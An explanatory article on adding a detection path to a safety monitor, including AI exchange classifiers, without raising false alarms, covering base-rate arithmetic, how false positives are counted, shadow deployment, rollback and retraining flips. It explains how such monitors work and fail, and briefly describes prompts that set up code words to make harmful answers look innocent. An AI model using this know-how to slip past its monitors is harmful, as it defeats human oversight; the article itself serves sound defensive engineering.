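# Adding a detection to a safety monitor without raising its false alarms

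## What a monitor is and what a new detection adds to its errors

A safety monitor is an automated system that checks the activity of people, programs or AI systems and raises an alert or blocks the activity when it classifies that activity as harmful. The oldest large field of this work is intrusion detection, the automated search for break-ins in computer logs, which dates from about 1980. AI companies now run monitors that work in much the same way to check what people ask of AI models and what the models write or do in response.

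Most monitors are modified after they are built. Attackers change their methods or a new kind of misuse appears, and the operator (the person or organisation that runs the monitor and can change it or switch it off) wants the monitor to catch the new activity. The operator usually adds a detection path, which is a rule, classifier or probe with its own condition for firing. The new path will almost certainly fire on some harmless activity too. An engineer can use a short calculation to work out how much, and whether the monitor still catches everything it caught before.

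### Two monitors

A security operations centre watches an organisation's computers for attacks. Sensors on the network and individual machines produce logs, detection rules look for suspicious patterns in them, and a central system collects the resulting alerts in a queue. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes three tiers of staff who work through the queue. The first sorts alerts, the second investigates and escalates incidents, and the third does forensics and goes looking for threats. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies the centre that protects a supercomputing facility at the University of Illinois. The centre had nine staff, and its network monitoring tool alone produced 115 million alerts between 2018 and 2022, or 24,000 to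 134,000 a day. About 0.01% of them related to successful attacks.

The other example is a classifier that reads exchanges with an AI model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one that the AI company Anthropic built to stop its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This "exchange classifier" first assesses the user's prompt by itself. Then, as the model produces its answer, the classifier judges each batch of tokens (word fragments) in light of the prompt. It needs the prompt because an answer about "food flavorings" can look innocent when the prompt has set up the phrase as code for chemical reagents. If the classifier fires, the user gets a refusal. No analyst reviews the alarm first, so a false alarm affects a harmless user, whereas in the operations centre it goes to a member of staff.

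Both kinds of monitor usually require someone to decide how readily they should raise an alarm. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest version for AI outputs, in which a separate model gives each stretch of text a safety score and the monitor raises an alarm the first time the score drops below a fixed threshold. A higher threshold flags more of the unsafe text, but also more of the safe text. Hand-written rules have no score, but they involve the same trade-off. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Stefan Axelsson observed that a more general attack signature will match more variants of an attack but also cause more false alarms. A catch rate is therefore of little use without the false alarm rate, because a monitor that flags everything has a perfect catch rate.

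### Four counts and the rates they give

Suppose a monitor reads 1,000,000 exchanges with an AI model every day, and 20 of them are harmful. It fires on 16 of the 20. It also fires on 0.05% of the harmless ones, which comes to about 500. Every exchange falls into one of four cells:

| | Monitor fires | Monitor stays silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 16 (true positives) | 4 (false negatives) | 20 |
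| Harmless | 500 (false positives) | 999,480 (true negatives) | 999,980 |

The top row gives recall, the share of harmful cases that the monitor catches (16 out of 20, or 80%). The bottom row gives the false-positive rate, the share of harmless cases that it flags (500 out of 999,980, or 0.05%). The first column gives precision, the share of alerts that are about harmful cases (16 out of 516, or 3.1%). The base rate is the share of all activity that is harmful (20 in 1,000,000), and it describes the traffic rather than the monitor.

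Recall is also called the true positive rate, detection rate or power, and *SoK: Evaluations in Industrial Intrusion Detection Research* (2023) lists "fall-out" as another name for the false-positive rate. Differences in denominator matter more than differences in name. Ndichu and colleagues study what happens to alerts after a monitor has raised them, so their false-positive rate is a share of benign *alerts*. That rate can be far larger than 0.05% without the monitor being any worse. People also disagree about which alerts count as false positives, since a rule can correctly match activity that turns out to have a good explanation.

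In practice, operators mostly cannot see one of the four cells, the harmful exchanges that the monitor misses. Somebody can check an alert, but nothing marks a missed exchange as different from the 999,480 harmless ones around it. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI has acknowledged that it cannot yet measure its own monitoring's false-negative rates with confidence on open-ended real traffic without more targeted tests. An operator would therefore have to estimate the 80% in the example from staged attacks or known cases.

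The other figures are less arbitrary. The false-positive rate comes from Cunningham and colleagues, who ran their finished system in shadow deployment (on live traffic, recording verdicts without blocking) from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. It flagged 0.05% of queries, a share of all traffic, including harmful exchanges. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate on harmless queries. The two rates are nearly equal when harm is this rare. In the example, the monitor flags 0.0516% of all traffic and 0.05% of harmless traffic.

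### Why rare harm makes most alerts false

The monitor's precision is only 3.1%, even though it classifies 99.95% of harmless exchanges correctly. Axelsson's paper explains how both can be true, starting with the example of a medical test. The test is 99% accurate on both the sick and the healthy, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because 1% of the large healthy population is many more people than 99% of the tiny sick one. People tend to ignore how rare the disease is when they estimate this chance, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

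For a monitor with recall *r* and false-positive rate *f*, reading activity with base rate *b*, the same reasoning gives

precision = *b* × *r* / (*b* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

The first term is the true alerts as a share of all activity, and the second is the false ones. Axelsson imagined a small computer installation that writes 1,000,000 log records a day and has two intrusions in that time, each touching ten records, so *b* is 2 in 100,000, the base rate in the example above. With perfect recall and a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, precision is 66%. If recall falls to 70%, precision falls only to about 58%. But if the false-positive rate rises to 1 in 1,000 while recall stays perfect, precision drops to about 2%.

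Dividing true alerts by false ones makes the asymmetry easier to see:

true alerts per false alert = *b* / (1 − *b*) × *r* / *f*

Recall cannot exceed 100%, so a monitor that already catches 80% can improve this ratio by at most a quarter, which in the example would raise precision from 3.1% to 3.8%. The false-positive rate has much more room to improve, and cutting it to a tenth would raise precision to 24%. Cunningham and colleagues report a flag rate of 0.38% for the system that preceded theirs. At the example's base rate and recall, a false-positive rate of 0.38% would mean 3,800 false alerts a day and a precision of 0.4%. When harm is rare and recall is reasonably high, precision therefore depends almost entirely on the false-positive rate. Axelsson concluded that an intrusion detector is limited more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognise attacks.

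Axelsson called the probabilities in his argument subjective and asked for measurements. The number of false alarms depends on his choice of unit. If ten log records make one event, the installation has 100,000 events a day, and a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 gives one false alarm a day. Counting single records at the same rate would give ten, but precision would be the same. The argument weakens as harm becomes more common, though Axelsson remarked that an installation where intrusions made up 30% of activity would have a serious problem anyway. Yang and colleagues' measurement fits his argument well. Their 0.01% is a share of alerts, so it is closer to precision than to a base rate, and it is much lower than any precision in the worked example.

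Two decades later, *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that researchers still had no clear idea of what a "low" false alarm rate was. Most of the machine-learning detectors it considered had rates of around one in a hundred, and a rare exception had a rate of one in a thousand. At one in a hundred, a monitor checking a million exchanges a day would raise around 10,000 false alerts daily.

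Laboratory tests hide the effect. If the monitor from the example is tested on a set that is half harmful and half harmless, its recall and false-positive rate don't change, but its precision is 99.9%. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends precision and recall for detecting rare events, but warns that both can mislead when the test data overrepresent the rare class. It also asks researchers to discuss false positives in relation to the base rate, so that readers can see the workload.

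### Adding a second path

Now an engineer adds a detection path to the example monitor to catch a kind of misuse that the monitor tends to miss. The new path has a false-positive rate of 0.02%, so it fires on about 200 harmless exchanges a day. The monitor was already firing on 50 of those, so the path adds 150 new false alarms. It also catches two of the four harmful exchanges that the monitor previously missed.

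| | Old monitor | What the new path adds | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| True alerts a day | 16 | 2 | 18 |
| False alerts a day | 500 | 150 | 650 |
| Recall | 80% | 10 points | 90% |
| False-positive rate | 0.05% | 0.015 points | 0.065% |
| Precision | 3.1% | 1.3% | 2.7% |

The middle column is the one to use when deciding whether to keep the path. The old monitor raises about 31 false alerts for each harmful exchange it catches, and the new path raises 75 for each additional one. That may be worthwhile if the two extra catches are people trying to make a weapon, but it may not be if the 150 extra alerts each take an analyst ten minutes. The overall figures don't show this difference clearly, because precision falls only from 3.1% to 2.7% and the false-positive rate rises by only 0.015 percentage points. That rise amounts to 30% more false alarms, which is what the people who handle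 the alerts will notice.

The two paths here are joined by OR: the monitor fires if either of them does. *Survey of Network Intrusion Detection Methods* (2020) describes this arrangement for a pair of detectors working in parallel, and notes that it may catch more attacks than one detector alone while adding to the false positives. (Engineers can also chain detectors, so that one checks the other's alerts, and then the sums are different.) For OR the rule is

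combined false-positive rate = rate of A + rate of B − rate at which both fire

The subtraction keeps an exchange that sets off both paths from being counted twice. In the example, the combined false-alarm rate is 0.05% + 0.02% − 0.005% = 0.065%. Recall is calculated the same way, using harmful exchanges instead of harmless ones, so a new path can have high recall and still add nothing if it catches only what the monitor already caught.

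The overlap has to be measured because a guess can be far off. If the two paths made their mistakes independently, both would fire on the same harmless exchange about once in ten days, but in the example they do so 50 times a day. One would expect that much overlap if both paths react to the same surface features, such as a chemical term in a homework question.

When a new path is joined to a monitor by OR, the combined false alarm rate can't be lower than the rate of either path. The addition therefore leaves the false alarms unchanged only if every false alarm from the new path duplicates an existing one, which is true of hardly any useful path. For most additions, "no more false alarms" is too strict a promise, and an engineer can realistically offer only a false alarm rate that the operator has agreed to in advance.

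It also explains how a monitor can become noisy without anyone having written a noisy rule. If a monitor has 500 paths, each with a false-positive rate of 0.001%, then each path produces ten false alerts a day on a million exchanges, and its author could fairly call it quiet. But if the paths rarely fire on the same exchanges, together they produce close to 5,000 false alerts a day. Even if they caught all 20 harmful exchanges between them, precision would be 0.4%. Five hundred is a realistic number, since Ndichu and colleagues put the rule sets of large organisations in the hundreds to thousands. To keep 500 non-overlapping paths within 650 false alerts a day, each may raise only 1.3. A limit that looks strict for a single path can therefore be far too loose when it applies to every path.

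### What the engineer has to show

A regression is a change that worsens something that used to work. For a monitor, that means a new false alarm or a lost catch. Either can go unnoticed in the totals. If an update raises a monitor's catches from 16 to 18, it may have added two and lost none, or it may have added all four that the monitor used to miss and lost two that it used to catch.

An engineer who wants to add a detection therefore has three claims to support. The first is that the monitor now catches the new target, which in the example means the two exchanges it used to miss. The second is that it still catches the same 16 it caught before. The third is that the added false alarms, 150 a day in the example, stay within a limit the operator agreed to before seeing the result.

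## What counts as a false positive

An operator who agrees to 150 extra false alarms a day also has to agree on how to count them. Two reviewers can accept the same facts about an alert and still disagree about whether it was false. They can also agree that a monitor raised 500 false alerts but report very different rates, because 500 is 0.05% of the example monitor's harmless exchanges and 97% of its alerts. "No more false positives" has no fixed meaning until the operator decides which alerts count as false and what total to divide them by.

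### Four things people call a false positive

In the simplest kind of false positive, a rule matches something it was not meant to match. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) quotes an analyst whose customer sells a "drop table", apparently a fold-down side table. "Drop table" is also a database command that deletes data, and attackers type such commands into web forms hoping the site will run them (SQL injection). Every sale of the furniture set off the SQL injection alarm.

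The same analyst complained about a rule that flags computers with vulnerable versions of Java. The rule is always right, but many companies have a lot of these computers, and some keep them because older systems depend on them. Alahmadi and colleagues call this a benign trigger, a correct alert with a legitimate explanation.

The line between these two cases is less clear than it looks. The injection rule did find the words its author wrote it to find, and Alahmadi and colleagues mention the drop table while discussing benign triggers. A workable test is to compare the alert's message with what happened. Nobody injected anything into the furniture seller's database, so that alert was wrong, but the old Java was there. An engineer may be able to fix the injection rule by rewriting it, but no rewording will separate old Java that a company has decided to tolerate from old Java that it has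 overlooked.

Studies disagree on whether an alert about a real but failed attack is a false positive. *Ruling the Unruly* (Teuwen, Mulders and colleagues, 2025) studied a commercial security operations centre that reports an incident only if at least one step of an attack succeeded. Over 390 days, two of its customers' networks produced about 30 million alerts and 42 incidents. The paper scores a rule by taking the number of alerts it raised, subtracting the number of incidents it helped to detect, and dividing by the days it was active. Alerts about failed attacks therefore count as false positives, and so do nine of the ten alerts if a rule fires ten times on one incident. Alahmadi and colleagues don't count failed attacks as false positives, because they are still malicious and have no business justification.

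A centre that can do nothing about most of the internet's background scanning has good reason to count only successful attacks as true positives. But failed attempts sometimes carry information. Teuwen and colleagues make an exception for attempts from inside the network, because an attacker may already control the machine making them. Yang and colleagues traced one successful break-in at their supercomputing centre and found that the same attacker had scanned the network on five days about a month earlier, raising five alerts. A rule that counts only successful attacks would label all five alerts false positives.

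Finally, an operator can block harmless requests on purpose. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the company's classifiers block so that fewer harmful ones get through. The classifier is working as intended, but the user still gets no answer to a reasonable question. If operators didn't count these blocks as false positives, they could widen the margin without reporting any new ones.

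### Where the 99% comes from

Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 practitioners online, then interviewed 21 from seven operations centres for about an hour each. Fourteen of the 20 survey respondents agreed that their tools frequently produce false positives, and two disagreed. The 99% figure in the paper's title comes from one interviewee, a lead analyst at a company that monitors other firms' networks. The analyst said that 99% of the alarms were false positives and that staff still had to look at them.

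The paper concludes that the 99% is mostly benign triggers, but nobody counted the alarms. The conclusion relies on other interviewees, especially an incident responder at a different company who supplied the term "benign trigger" and said such alarms were very common in his experience. The paper is therefore good evidence of how analysts use the term "false positive" but weak evidence of how often rules misfire. The survey answers also varied widely. One respondent said that one in every 100 alerts investigated was a real threat, and another said 50 in every 200.

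Even taken at face value, 99% is the share of alerts that are false. It corresponds to a precision of 1% and doesn't measure how often the tools fire on harmless activity. Others lose these details when they repeat the number. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026) write in *The Exclusion Ratchet* that analysts describe false-positive rates approaching 99%, which turns one person's remark about alarms into a general finding about rates.

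### One set of alerts, several answers

Yang and colleagues did count. Their 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day are the averages of two periods, and the number on a single day could be higher or lower. The centre averaged about 134,700 alerts a day between April 2018 and August 2020, when a new kind of botnet (a network of hijacked machines) was among those scanning it. From December 2020 to July 2022, with better-tuned rules, it averaged about 25,000. The researchers sorted only the alerts of the later period by cause:

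| Cause | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attack | 3,948,645 | 27.37% |
| Benign trigger | 7,057,012 | 48.91% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 23.72% |

If only successful attacks count as true alerts, 99.99% of the alerts were false. If failed attacks also count as true, the figure is 73%. If an alert is false only when the rule matched wrongly, the figure is at most 24%, because any wrong matches must be among the unknowns. The study doesn't list wrong matches separately, so their exact rate can't be determined from it.

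To label failed attacks, the researchers began with alerts where the centre's equipment had automatically blocked the sender. The equipment was set to block only on patterns that gave high confidence of an attack, but 39% of the alerts it acted on turned out to be benign triggers. To find benign triggers, two of the centre's analysts worked with the researchers to go through the alert categories, list known addresses, and question users and administrators. They accepted only clear cases, so the 49% figure for benign triggers is a minimum. These triggers included about 2.7 million alerts from outside firms the centre had hired to test its security, and another 2.6 million reports of logging failures, which had nothing to do with attacks.

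The 0.01% depends heavily on one incident. The 1,114 true alerts came from only three incidents, and a single compromised database server accounts for 1,101 of them. Without that incident, the share of alerts that were true would fall from about one in 13,000 to one in 1.1 million. An operator who used this share to judge a rule change would mostly be measuring whether an attack that triggers many alerts had occurred.

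### Who could label the hard cases

In an authorised penetration test, an organisation hires specialists to attack its own systems. The monitor should fire, but nobody needs to respond. Whoever commissioned the test can label the alert because they know the test's dates, permitted targets and source addresses. An analyst who sees only the traffic may be unable to label it. For example, Teuwen and colleagues discuss a rule that fires on any incoming web request containing the name of OpenVAS, a scanning tool that both testers and attackers use. The security team's own records can also be incomplete. In Yang and colleagues' data, the most persistent apparent attacker, active on 573 days, was a scanner that a member of the centre had set up to test the centre's blocking system but had not documented.

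With an AI model, the reviewer usually has only the conversation. Anthropic says in its account of the cyber safeguards on Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026, that legitimate penetration testing differs from the harmful kind in who is doing it and under what authorisation. An attacker can claim to have permission just as an authorised tester can. The company therefore intends to block both until it has better ways to limit access to people it can trust. Under that policy, blocking an authorised tester is correct, though the tester would surely call it a false positive.

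A nightly backup resembles data theft because both move a large amount of data to another machine. The administrator who runs the backup could label the alert using the schedule, the account that started the job and the owner of the destination. The schedule alone isn't enough, since a thief could copy data at the same hour. An outside security company may have none of this information. Alahmadi and colleagues describe analysts who investigated heavy traffic from a customer to another firm and found that the customer had recently bought that firm. Another analyst said that some customers' network diagrams are classified, so analysts never see them.

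A block on a doctor's question about a toxin may or may not be a false positive, depending on whether the label describes the person or the content. A toxicologist could read the exchange and judge how much it would help a poisoner. Confirming that the user is a doctor would require checking a licence or an employer, which still wouldn't show what the doctor intends to do. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defines false positives by content, as cases where a classifier fires on something outside its scope. The company's August 2026 update let through more clinical questions but kept toxicology in scope, because the same knowledge can be used for good or harm. By this definition, blocking a doctor's question about lab results would be a false positive, but blocking the same doctor's toxicology question would not.

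Many of these disputes are easier to settle if reviewers record both whether each alert was right about what happened and whether the activity was harmful. The penetration test alert was right about harmless activity, while the furniture sale alert was wrong about what happened, and that activity was harmless too. Reviewers still have to decide whether a failed attack counts as harm.

Reviewers also make mistakes. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of one operations centre real alarms from their own workplace and asked whether each pointed to a true security problem, and why. The employees' decisions were correct 83% of the time, but they could hardly ever justify them correctly. Twelve people are too few to settle the error rate, but a rate near 17% would be a serious problem when real harm is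 rare. If reviewers mislabelled 17% of both the true and the false alerts from the example monitor, they would call 85 of the 500 false alerts and 13 of the 16 true ones real, and measured precision would be 19% instead of 3.1%.

### Choosing a denominator

The 0.05% that Cunningham and colleagues measured is a share of requests. Users are more likely to notice how many of their sessions contain a false alarm, and a session can contain many requests. If each harmless request has the same independent chance *p* of setting off the monitor, the chance of at least one false alarm in a session of *n* requests is

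1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* at 0.05%, this gives:

| Requests in the session | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05% |
| 10 | 0.5% |
| 100 | 4.9% |
| 500 | 22% |

Real requests are not independent, because those in one session tend to share a topic and a user. A classifier that reads each answer in the context of the conversation also processes the same earlier text repeatedly. A nurse who asks twenty questions about overdoses may set off the monitor many times, while someone planning a holiday never does.

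Suppose a monitor raises 500 false alarms on 1,000,000 harmless requests, split into 10,000 sessions of 100. If every alarm falls in a different session, the alarms affect 500 sessions, or 5%, which is the highest possible rate. If the alarms are independent, they affect about 488 sessions, or 4.9%. If they come in groups of ten to a session, they affect 50 sessions, or 0.5%. If they fill five sessions completely, the rate per session is 0.05%, the same as the rate per request. For sessions of this length, the same rate per request can therefore produce rates per session that differ by a factor of 100, so an operator who cares about sessions has to measure the rate per session directly.

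Security alerts can cluster strongly. Yang and colleagues report that machines on their network averaged 0.14 alerts per four-hour window, with a standard deviation of 12.65. If the alerts had arrived independently and at the same rate on every machine, the standard deviation would have been about 0.37.

Many published rates also include correct blocks. At the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic said that the model's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. When they trigger, a less capable model answers instead. This fallback rate includes sessions in which the safeguards were right to trigger, so we can't calculate the false-positive rate from it without knowing how many of those there were. Its similarity to the 4.9% above is a coincidence, because the 4.9% comes from a different system's 0.05% rate and an assumed 100 requests per session.

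Treating the fallback rate as the false-positive rate can hide a drop in detection. Suppose 2,000 of 100,000 sessions are harmful, and the safeguards trigger in 1,500 of the harmful sessions and 2,500 of the harmless ones. The fallback rate is 4%, while the false-positive rate is 2,500 out of 98,000, or 2.6%. If an update then breaks something and the safeguards catch only 500 harmful sessions, the fallback rate falls to 3%. That looks like an improvement for ordinary users, but they still get 2,500 false alarms.

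For a monitor whose alerts go to people, working time may be the best unit for measuring false positives. Two hundred alerts that an analyst can dismiss in five seconds each take 17 minutes, while five alerts that need two hours each take ten hours. Counting alerts would wrongly rank the first group as the greater burden. The count also depends on how the software groups events. Yang and colleagues' monitoring tool merged a scan of many machines into one alert, and when the researchers counted a separate alert for each machine, 14 million alerts became 49 million. Merging alerts could therefore halve the number of false ones without making the monitor more accurate.

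After automatic blocking, that centre still had about 13,800 alerts a day for its nine staff. If all nine worked eight hours every day only on alerts, they would have about 19 seconds for each one.

### What to write down before the change

The engineer and the operator should write down the label rule before anyone sees the new alerts, and apply it to both the old and new versions. For the example monitor, the rule might say that an alert is a false positive if the exchange falls outside the written policy on harmful content, whoever the user is. It might add that blocks inside a safety margin count as false positives and that failed attempts to obtain harmful content do not. Other operators could reasonably choose a different rule, but they can't change it partway through the comparison, because relabelling failed attacks alone can move the false share from 99.99% to 73%, according to Yang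 and colleagues' figures.

They should also name the people who will label the alerts and say whether those people will see only the alert, the whole conversation, or outside records such as test schedules and proof of a user's profession. A second reviewer should label some of the same alerts to show how often the two disagree. Harmless requests are a good default denominator for the false positive rate. If false alarms disrupt users' sessions or take up analysts' time, the rate per session or per analyst-hour should be reported too.

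The agreement also has to cover alerts that nobody can classify as true or false. Yang and colleagues could not explain almost a quarter of theirs. If successful and failed attacks both count as true, the share of true alerts is 27% with the unknowns counted as false, 36% with them left out, and 51% with them counted as true. Ndichu and colleagues define a separate "uninvestigated rate" for alerts that never receive a decision. It is useful alongside their false-positive rate, which counts only benign alerts that an analyst has wrongly called malicious, so a team could lower that rate by leaving alerts unopened.

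The simplest way to report a new detection path's false alarms is to give the lowest and highest possible counts. The path in the example adds 152 alerts a day. Suppose reviewers find two of them harmful and 120 harmless, and cannot decide about the other 30. The path has then added between 120 and 150 false alarms. If the agreed limit is 130, whether the path passes depends on how the operator counts the undecided alerts, so the operator has to state the rule beforehand.

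## Keeping a new detection separate from the old ones

To hold a new detection path to 130 false alarms a day, an operator needs to know which alerts came from that path. The old paths in the example monitor raise 516 alerts a day, and the new one adds 152. If all 668 go into one list without labels, reviewers have to work out what caused each alert before they can count the new path's false alarms.

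Engineers therefore try to isolate a new path, which means meeting three conditions:

- Anyone who reads an alert can trace it to the path that caused it.
- The operator can switch off the new path alone.
- Switching it off restores the old behaviour exactly, so that the monitor gives the same verdict on every case as it would have given before the change.

The last condition can fail even when the switch works. Cloudflare (2025), a company that carries and filters traffic for many websites, described an outage that began when it switched off some firewall rules it was only testing. These rules had not affected customers while they were on. The company had used the same switch before, but never on a rule that ran another set of rules. The software skipped the test rules as intended, then crashed when it looked for their results. For about 25 minutes, websites that account for 28% of the company's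 web traffic returned errors.

### The steps from draft to release

A new detection first needs its own identifier and version. The Core Rule Set (CRS), a collection of rules for firewalls that protect websites, gives every rule a number. For example, rule 920160, shown in the CRS project's *Anomaly Scoring*, matches when a header that should contain only digits contains something else. When a rule matches, the firewall typically logs the rule's number, the data that matched and the web address. For a classifier, the version should cover both the threshold and the trained weights, because changing either changes verdicts.

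It should also cover any parts that several paths share. *Detection Engineering*, a guide by the security firm NVISO to managing detection rules like software, recommends sharing filters and functions across rules so that engineers can change them in one place. But an edit to a shared filter or function for the new path can also change how old rules behave, even if their own text stays the same.

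During testing, the new path should send its output somewhere separate. Elastic's *Validate and test rules*, a guide to the company's security software, suggests copying the rule into a separate workspace, where it can raise alerts without notifying the team.

Next, engineers replay the same recorded activity through the old and new versions and compare their alerts case by case. Elastic's software has a preview that does part of this by listing what a single rule would have flagged in the past, without creating any alerts. The company suggests a period of 7 to 14 days, to include both weekdays and weekends. Engineers can check that the results include known attacks, such as those from a security exercise. Replay can't test the new version on activity that the old monitor prevented. If the old monitor stopped a conversation at the third message, the record has no fourth message for the new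 path to read.

In shadow deployment, the new path records its verdicts on live traffic without acting on them. This method uses current activity but only partly avoids this problem, because the old paths keep blocking. *Applying software engineering discipline to threat detection* recommends doing this for at least seven days, then checking the number of matches, sampling a dozen, and deciding whether to adjust, promote or drop the rule. Seven days and a dozen matches are better treated as minimums than as targets. A job that runs once a month has only about a 23% chance of falling within a given week. In seven days the example path would raise 1,064 alerts, 14 of them true, and a random dozen would contain none of the true ones about 85% of the time.

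After a successful shadow period, the operator can turn the path on for a small group. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes a staged rollout that the security company adopted after an update crashed Windows computers running its software. New detections that pass a first trial go to larger and larger groups of customers. At each stage the company waits and collects data, and it can withdraw the detection if computers crash or slow down, or if false positives spike.

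The final step is to prepare the rollback before anyone needs it. NVISO recommends keeping rules in a version control system, which records who changed what and why, and lets engineers restore an earlier version. Engineers should practise the rollback on the kind of detection path they are about to add, and time how long it takes.

### Four ways to add a detection

How much these steps can guarantee depends on how engineers combine the new detection with the old ones. The table assumes that they leave the old thresholds unchanged wherever the design allows it.

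| Way of adding | Can the monitor lose an old catch? | Can it raise a new false alarm? |
|---|---|---|
| Separate path joined by OR | No | Yes, from the new path |
| New first stage that escalates to the old classifier | Yes, if the first stage fails to escalate it | No |
| Weighted combination of old and new scores | Yes | Yes |
| Retraining one classifier | Yes | Yes |

When OR combines the old and new paths, the new path cannot cancel an old alert. The monitor therefore keeps all its old catches and false alarms, and any extra alert must come from the new path. This follows from the design, so engineers need to test it only to confirm that they implemented it correctly.

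In a cascade, a first stage that uses little compute checks every case, and a more accurate second stage checks only the cases that the first stage flags. If an engineer puts a new first stage in front of the old classifier, the cascade can't raise a false alarm that the old classifier wouldn't have raised alone. But it will lose any of the old classifier's catches that the new stage doesn't flag. Adding a new trigger that sends more cases to an existing second stage keeps the old catches, but the second stage may now fire on harmless cases that never used to reach it. Those alerts will be attributed to a classifier that nobody has changed, unless the log also records what caused the escalation.

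A weighted combination adds scores together and compares the total with one threshold. In the Core Rule Set, each match adds between 2 and 5 points, depending on how severe the rule's author considered it, and by default the firewall blocks an incoming request that reaches 5. Suppose an ordinary request has always matched one 3-point rule and gone through. If a new 2-point rule also matches it, the firewall blocks the request, although neither rule could have blocked it alone. New rules can only add points, so the firewall still blocks everything it blocked before. Averaging is riskier because a new classifier can lower the combined score. Suppose the threshold is 0 and the old classifier gives a harmful exchange +1. If the new one gives it −2, the average is −0.5 and the monitor no longer flags the exchange.

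The CRS project's *Paranoia Levels* calls it bad practice to raise the shared threshold in response to new false alarms, because the firewall then lets through attacks that it used to block. Some kinds of attack match only one rule and score 5 points, so a firewall with a threshold of 10 would never stop them. The project offers a form of shadow deployment instead. It groups its rules into four levels of strictness, and an operator can run the rules of a higher level without counting their points. Those rules log their matches but can't cause a block. Once the operator has dealt with the false positives, they start counting the points.

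### What separate paths still share

Paths joined by OR can still interfere with one another if they share a queue, a rate limit or a computer. Suppose the team behind the example monitor can read 600 alerts a day. It could read all 516 of the old alerts, but the new path raises the total to 668. If the team skips 68 at random, it reads about 90% of the alerts. The monitor now makes 18 true catches a day instead of 16, but the team reads only 16.2 of them on average. The new path therefore adds about 0.2 catches a day to what the team reads, instead of 2, even though every path works as designed.

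Deduplication can hide old alerts too. If a monitor keeps only one alert per user per hour and the new path fires first, the old path's alert never appears. Elastic advises engineers to preview how its version of deduplication groups events before a rule goes live. An optional setting in the Core Rule Set can have a similar effect. It lets the firewall block a request after reading its headers but before reading its body, so a new header rule can hide alerts from an old body rule. If engineers later correct the header rule, previously hidden false alarms from the body rule may appear unexpectedly.

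A path in shadow deployment also uses computing power. *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019* (Graham-Cumming, 2019) describes a new firewall rule that Cloudflare deployed in a mode that recorded matches without blocking anything. The rule contained a badly written search pattern that used up the capacity of the processors handling web traffic, and the company lost about 80% of its traffic. Cloudflare's tests checked whether rules blocked the right requests, but not how much processing they used. The company released ordinary software in stages, starting with a site that only employees used, but skipped these stages for firewall rules so that it could respond quickly to new attacks.

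The other conditions for isolation also failed in this incident. The rollback plan required building the whole firewall twice, which took too long, so engineers switched off the entire firewall worldwide. The faulty rule wasn't blocking anything, but customers lost the protection of all the other rules for 45 minutes while engineers confirmed the cause and prepared a fix.

CrowdStrike's crash in July 2024 also came from shared software. A new detection was the first to check the 21st field of a certain kind of input, but the program that ran the detections supplied only 20 fields. Earlier detections had accepted any value in that field, so the program had never needed to read it. The company's validator approved the new detection because it was also written for 21 fields.

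Engineers can test for this kind of interference by replaying the same activity through the old monitor and the new monitor with its new path switched off. Both should produce the same alerts in the same order, and the same number should reach the team. Engineers should also compare processing time with the new path on and off, because comparing alerts would not have revealed Cloudflare's problem.

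### Retraining and negative flips

Retraining one classifier on old and new examples offers the weakest guarantee, because training can change any of its verdicts. Researchers call a case that the old model got right and the new model gets wrong a negative flip. The reverse is a positive flip. If both rates are shares of all cases, then

change in accuracy = positive flip rate − negative flip rate

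Higher accuracy can therefore hide many negative flips. The term comes from *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), in which Yan, Xiong and colleagues studied updates to image classifiers. They trained the same network twice on the same data, changing only the random starting point. Both versions were 78.3% accurate, but they differed on 10.4% of the images. If one version was right on half of those images and the other version on the other half, replacing one with the other would introduce errors on 5.2% of all the images without raising overall accuracy.

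Their remedy, focal distillation, penalises the new model for departing from the old one, especially where the old one was right:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × Σ [α + β × *c*] × *d*

The sum runs over the training examples. For each example, *c* is 1 if the old model was right and 0 otherwise, and *d* is the distance between the two models' outputs. The constant α sets how closely the new model must follow the old one in general, β sets how closely it must follow the old one's correct answers, and λ sets the weight of the whole penalty. In one test, the penalty cut negative flips from 6.44% to 2.35%, with almost no change in the error rate. Averaging the outputs of many networks cut them further, to 1.70%, but required about 15 times as many parameters, and Yan and colleagues considered it impractical for large-scale use.

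*Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) found the same problem in text classifiers. It proposed measuring flips on a fixed set of cases, which could include the ones an operator most needs to get right. Later work has reduced the number of flips without eliminating them. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2025) tested image classifiers that had to learn additional categories. Without any remedy, 14% of cases flipped on one dataset and 9% on another. The paper's best methods reduced this to about 9% and 6%. A monitor that still only separates harmful from harmless activity may do better, since its training adds no output categories.

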